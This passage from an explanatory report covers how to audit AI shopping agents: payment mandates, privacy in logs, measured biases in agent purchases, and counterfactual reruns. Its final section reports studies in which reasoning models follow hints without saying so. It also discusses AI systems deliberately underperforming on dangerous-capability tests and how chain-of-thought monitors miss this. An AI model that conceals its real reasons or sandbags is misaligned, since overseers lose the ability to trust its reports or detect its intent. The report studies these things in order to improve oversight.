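The proof is weaker if the user's approval doesn't match what they wanted. The agent drafts the mandates, so if it leaves out a requirement that the shoes be waterproof, the user has to notice the omission on the confirmation screen. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it intends to buy, but people in the studies of Magentic-UI and HANSEL often overlooked errors they were shown. A valid mandate also doesn't explain why the agent chose those shoes over others.

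The protocol allows merchants and payment companies to rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential, so the signature may not come from the user. One company may also supply both the agent and the confirmation screen. The main evidence of consent could then come from the company whose agent is in dispute.

Buyers may have trouble getting the evidence. AP2's specification names the shopping agent and the merchant, but not the user, as possible sources of the Checkout Mandate in a dispute. It leaves open how long anyone must keep the documents, how to retrieve them and how to resolve the dispute. PayPal describes the mandates as "dispute-grade evidence" for merchants. A buyer who wants to use them would probably need help from the company behind the agent.

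### Privacy, secrets and storage

A log detailed enough to check an AI system often contains a lot of personal information. The log required for face recognition includes the images that produced a match, some of which may show the wrong person. More complete logs of human oversight would show how long each employee spent on each decision, which an employer could use to monitor staff.

Keeping logs intact can conflict with deleting personal data. When police use AI to search recordings for a particular suspect, the AI Act generally requires them to request authorization from a court or similar authority within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. They must also document every use in the police file. In a simple hash chain, no one can recalculate an entry's hash after its text is deleted, so a lawful deletion looks like tampering.

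One solution is to fingerprint each entry separately and build the chain from those fingerprints. The police could then delete the text and keep its fingerprint, and the rest of the chain would still work. But a fingerprint can reveal a short or predictable text. Someone who suspects that the entry contained one of 1,000 names can compute the fingerprint for each name and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the entry before fingerprinting it, and deleting that number along with the text, prevents this.

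AP2 has the same risk, because payment companies receive a hash of the checkout without the list of goods. A company could try to identify a purchase by hashing likely orders and looking for a match. The specification therefore requires merchants to use signatures with a random element. It also requires agents to show each company only the conditions that company needs to check.

If an agent logs in to a website, a complete log of its actions would also contain the password or access key it used, and anyone who can read the log could then use the account. Software can mask such secrets, but it has to do so before it computes the fingerprints, and masking can remove evidence. In one of Anthropic's cases, the question was which of two credentials with the same name a system would use. If the log replaced both with asterisks, a reader couldn't tell. Giving each secret its own label would preserve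 the difference without revealing either one.

Storing logs usually costs less than reading them. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, with 50 screenshots per run at half a megabyte each. Six months of screenshots would take up about 45 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks. Wijk and colleagues investigated about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and used roughly $400,000 in AI model credits to analyze them and run experiments. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and the data still lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

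## Why an agent chose a product: what its action history cannot show

A shopping agent's history lists the searches it ran, the pages it opened and the item it bought. With this history and a signed mandate, reviewers can determine whether the agent bought what the user authorized. They often also want to know why the agent chose that item over the others, which the history doesn't show. Since 2025, several research groups have studied this by altering what agents see in online shops and checking whether the agents' purchases change.

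### A shop with shuffled products

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop whose page shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot of the page and a request to pick a good item, such as a stapler or mousepad, for someone with no particular requirements, and then puts one product in the cart.

Before each run, software shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. It also tagged some of them as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop), or with a notice that only a few were left. Because the software placed the products at random, those in the top row were on average no better than those below. If an agent chose top-row products more often, their position was the cause.

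The researchers analyzed nearly 4,000 runs for each of three models with a conditional logit, a standard model of choice between several options. It gives every product a score, to which price, position and each tag contribute. If a product has a probability *p* of being chosen and a change adds β to its score, the new probability is

*p*′ = *p*·e^β / (1 − *p* + *p*·e^β)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick tag adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^1.06, or about 2.89. A 10% chance therefore rises to 0.289 / (0.9 + 0.289), or 24%. The table gives the new probability after each of five changes, starting from 10%. The rows for position and price apply the formula to the paper's estimates.

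| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains the Overall Pick tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price falls by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Gains the Sponsored tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the top row was worth far more than a 10% discount. A seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double its price without losing sales to these agents. Columns also mattered. According to Columbia Business School, products on the left did best with GPT-4.1, in the middle with Claude Sonnet 4, and on the right with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

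Telling the agents to ignore position had no detectable effect on the position bias of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened Gemini's preference for the top row. Also telling them to put price first changed their choices a great deal. A 10% price cut normally raised the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing a product by about 18%, but by 165% with this instruction. Some position bias still remained.

The wording of a listing can also affect which product an agent buys. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite one mousepad's title, using only its real features. The new title put the size, material and non-slip surface near the front, and the mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points. Most rewrites had much smaller effects, and three-quarters had no statistically significant effect. An ordinary history of one of these purchases would include the new title but would not show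 whether the agent would have bought another mousepad under the old one.

The biases can also change without notice. Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash during the project. Being in the top row lowered a product's odds by about 7% with the preview version but raised them by about 80% with its replacement. A later poster by the same team, covering Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, again describes position effects that differ between models but doesn't give their size.

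### Choosing between two products

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents a simpler choice. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. Software edited the pages before the agent read them, for example by changing a price or adding "This product is a best seller!" under one title. The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 runs.

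Editing the prices helped the researchers find out what the agents were responding to. Among pairs with equal ratings, Llama 4 Maverick favored the cheaper product by 93 percentage points. When the researchers set the two prices equal in the same pairs, the preference disappeared, so the model was probably responding to the price itself rather than to another way cheaper products might differ, such as having plainer descriptions.

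GPT-4.1 Nano favored whichever product it viewed first by about 90 points, almost regardless of anything else. Most of the other models favored the product they viewed second, at least when ratings were equal. When ratings and prices were both equal, this preference reached 47 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5 and o3 had no detectable preference for either position.

Thirty people also made 50 choices each. Order shifted their choices by 4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The contrast with the agents is smaller than it looks, because people saw only the original pairs, in which ratings and prices differed. Only four of the 17 models had a detectable order effect in those pairs. People were not tested on the evenly matched pairs, where order affected the agents most.

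More reasoning seems to reduce the effect of position. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models at different levels of reasoning effort over 7,000 sessions and found that position affected the final choice mainly at the lower levels. This fits the results for GPT-5 and o3, which are reasoning models. Allouah and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main experiments because such models are slower, so the figures from those experiments may overstate the effect for agents that reason at length before buying.

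In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measure influence in terms of price. They show a model two equivalent products at the same price, add a sentence to one description, and then raise that product's price in steps. The sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest percentage increase at which the model chooses that product at most half the time. For example, if the model chooses it 60% of the time at an 8% increase and 40% of the time at a 12% increase, the price-equivalent is about 10%.

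At equal prices, six tested conditions each won at least 95% of choices, so they looked equally strong, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. One of the largest came from writing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" on one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other. The two sentences give the same information, so only the phrasing can explain the difference.

### One history, several possible reasons

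Explaining why an agent bought something partly means knowing what it would have bought if the page had been different. An action history can't show this because it records only the actual situation. MIT Media Lab, where some of Cherep's team work, describes the team's method as testing behavior under counterfactuals, which are situations that differ from the actual one in some chosen way.

Suppose two agents each buy a deck lamp for the invented Port Ellery ferry. Both leave this history:

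```
1  search   "deck lamp"   -> Harbor $38, Beacon $42, Pilot $45
2  open     Harbor
3  open     Beacon
4  open     Pilot
5  buy      Harbor, $38
```

One agent always buys the cheapest product, and the other always buys the first one listed. The Harbor lamp was both, so the two action histories are identical, and the user can't tell from them which agent is which. To find out, the user needs to run both agents again on a page where the cheapest product isn't listed first. The table adds a third possible agent, which always buys the Harbor brand.

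| The agent's rule | Original page | Harbor moved to last place, Pilot first | Harbor still first, but at $48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the cheapest | Harbor | Harbor | Beacon |
| Buy the first listed | Harbor | Pilot | Harbor |
| Buy the Harbor brand | Harbor | Harbor | Harbor |

Moving the lamp identifies the agent that chooses by position, but the other two still make the same purchase. Raising the price distinguishes those two. Each rerun can rule out only the reasons that would have led to a different purchase, so a choice with many possible reasons takes many reruns to explain. In the planting experiment on citations, researchers likewise change one passage and see whether the citation changes.

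A real agent may choose differently on an identical page, so a single changed purchase could be chance, and a tester has to run both the original and the altered version repeatedly. An agent can also have two reasons that are each sufficient. Suppose it buys a lamp that is both the cheapest and the only one with a badge. If it would still buy the lamp without the badge, and also at the same price as the others, changing one thing at a time will suggest that neither the price nor the badge mattered. The mock shop varied everything at once, which makes such combinations easier to detect.

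Averages over many runs can also hide why an agent chose a product. In the two-product test, the researchers put the product with the added sentence first in half the trials, so an agent that always picks the first option will choose that product exactly half the time. An agent with no preference would get the same score. Buecheler and colleagues therefore also check the results by position. They left one model, Llama-3.1-8B, out of their comparisons between models because position drove its choices.

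Even a well-measured average effect doesn't explain a particular purchase. If the Overall Pick tag raises a product's chance of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 from 10% to 24.3%, at most 10 of every 24.3 purchases made with the tag would have happened without it. The tag made the difference in at least 59% of purchases, but the action histories don't show which ones.

A more detailed history would narrow the possible reasons for the agent's choice. For example, it could include the order of the search results, which some logs leave out. But even a complete record of what the agent read and did contains only one price and one position for the Harbor lamp. Finding out how the agent would choose at other prices and positions requires other runs.

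A detailed record is still valuable because it makes a faithful rerun possible. The tester needs the exact pages, instructions and model version, and a live shop may have changed its prices or stock by the next day. The model may also have been withdrawn. After Google withdrew the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a customer whose agent had used it could no longer test why the agent had made a purchase, even with a detailed log.

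Users can sometimes run a crude test by asking an agent to choose again with the shop's results sorted differently, and to stop before paying. If the agent picks the new first item each time, position is a likely reason. Users can't easily test the effect of a badge or a seller's wording, because they don't control the page.

### What a single history can rule out

An agent can't respond to text it never received. If the history shows that it never opened the Beacon lamp's page, then a complaint in the reviews on that page did not affect its choice in that run. Many of the agents that Cherep and colleagues tested saw only the part of a page that fits on a screen, and most decided without scrolling. Anything lower down could not have affected those choices.

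If an agent never opened a product's page, the page's contents can be ruled out as a reason for skipping the product. The agent may still have skipped it because of the title or price in the search results, or because of something the model learned about the brand in training. In the mock shop, the agent receives all eight products in one screenshot, so almost nothing on the page can be ruled out from the history.

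A listing's position can affect whether an agent opens it. In Wadi and Ma's sessions, agents were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, though the effect was smaller than for people, and listings in the middle had the lowest chance of being inspected. If an agent never opened a listing, the user knows that it did not compare that product in detail, but would need other sessions to tell whether the listing's position was the reason.

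A history can also suggest why an agent chose a product. An agent that sorts the results by price before buying the cheapest item was probably looking for a low price. But sorting also puts the cheapest item at the top, so an agent that sorts by price out of habit and then takes the first result would leave the same history. The sorting is therefore good evidence that price affected the purchase, but weaker evidence that the agent compared prices when choosing.

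In a sample history from Cherep and colleagues, an agent looking at headphones noted the price ($38.99), the rating (70%, from two reviews) and a warning, added by the researchers as part of the experiment, that the product could not be returned. The note proves that the agent registered the warning, which a list of clicks would not, but it does not prove that the warning changed the agent's decision.

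### Whether written reasoning fills the gap

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, often including reasons that their actions alone don't reveal. If these were reliably the real reasons, users would rarely need to rerun the agent.

Cherep and colleagues had a language model read the agents' reasoning and notes and record which factors the agents mentioned and which seemed to decide the choice. Mentions of price, ratings and persuasive lines agreed fairly well with the measured effects. But the categories were price, rating, persuasive line and "other", with none for product order, so the analysis can't show whether agents that chose by order mentioned it. The researchers also warn that the reasoning may not reflect how the agents decided, and they consider the experiments more reliable.

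Another test is to look at how models explain plain mistakes. Allouah and colleagues showed models eight products that were identical except that one was cheaper. When a model picked a more expensive one, they examined its explanation. In some explanations, the model treated all eight as the same. In others, it identified the cheapest product but gave no reason for rejecting it, or dismissed the lower price as a display error or too small to matter.

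Comparing discounts gives some idea of whether "too small to matter" was the real reason, because the agent should then make fewer mistakes when the discount is larger. GPT-4o fits this pattern, choosing wrongly in 26% of runs with a 1% discount and 7% with a 10% discount. Claude Sonnet 3.5's error rate also fell, from 64% to 33%, but a third of its choices were still wrong even though a 10% discount is not trivial.

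Researchers have studied omitted reasons most directly by giving a model an exam question along with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model gives that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In an experiment of this kind that Anthropic published in 2025, reasoning models used hints without mentioning them.

In a larger test in March 2026, Young (*Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026) gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose developers publish the model files. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the hinted answer instead of the correct one. In 11.8% of these cases, about 1,240, neither the reasoning nor the final answer acknowledged the hint. Someone reading only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases.

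How models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. When it appealed to a professor's authority, models acknowledged it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases. They tended to mention other kinds only in the reasoning. Some answers may also be wrongly counted as following a hint, because the model might have chosen the same wrong answer without it. Asking the question again with no hint would help identify these cases, just as the altered pages do for the lamp.

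The measured share of omissions depends on the grader. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time according to one automated grader and 82.6% according to another. A keyword search found that the open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Keyword matching may be crude, but with a gap this large, a user who sees only the answer clearly misses much of what the reasoning discloses.

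Other researchers have compared what a reviewer, usually another model called a monitor, can infer from an agent's actions alone and from its actions together with its reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one common method, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. Testers change part of the agent's input and, if its behavior changes, check whether the monitor can infer the change in reasoning behind it.

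*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) explains why the reason for a behavior can matter more than the behavior itself. An AI system that deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities gives wrong answers, which are harmless in themselves and could equally be honest mistakes. A monitor that reads only the answers therefore has little evidence of whether the system underperformed on purpose.

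*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small "looped" models, which pass text through the same layers several times, and found that monitors did much worse when they saw only the final answer than when they saw the reasoning. In some examples, the reasoning explicitly linked the answer to a cue in the question, but the final answer left out the link, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation. A shopping agent's full history contains more than a final answer, so adding reasoning to that history could help monitors less.

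These results are a good reason to keep the agent's reasoning along with its actions. A tester can often find the influence in the reasoning and see what to change in a rerun. But a stated reason can be true of the product without being why the agent chose it. The agent that always buys the first lamp could write that it chose the Harbor lamp because it was the cheapest of the three. The user could check all three prices and confirm that it was the cheapest, but would discover that price wasn't the reason only by moving the lamp down the page and running the agent again.
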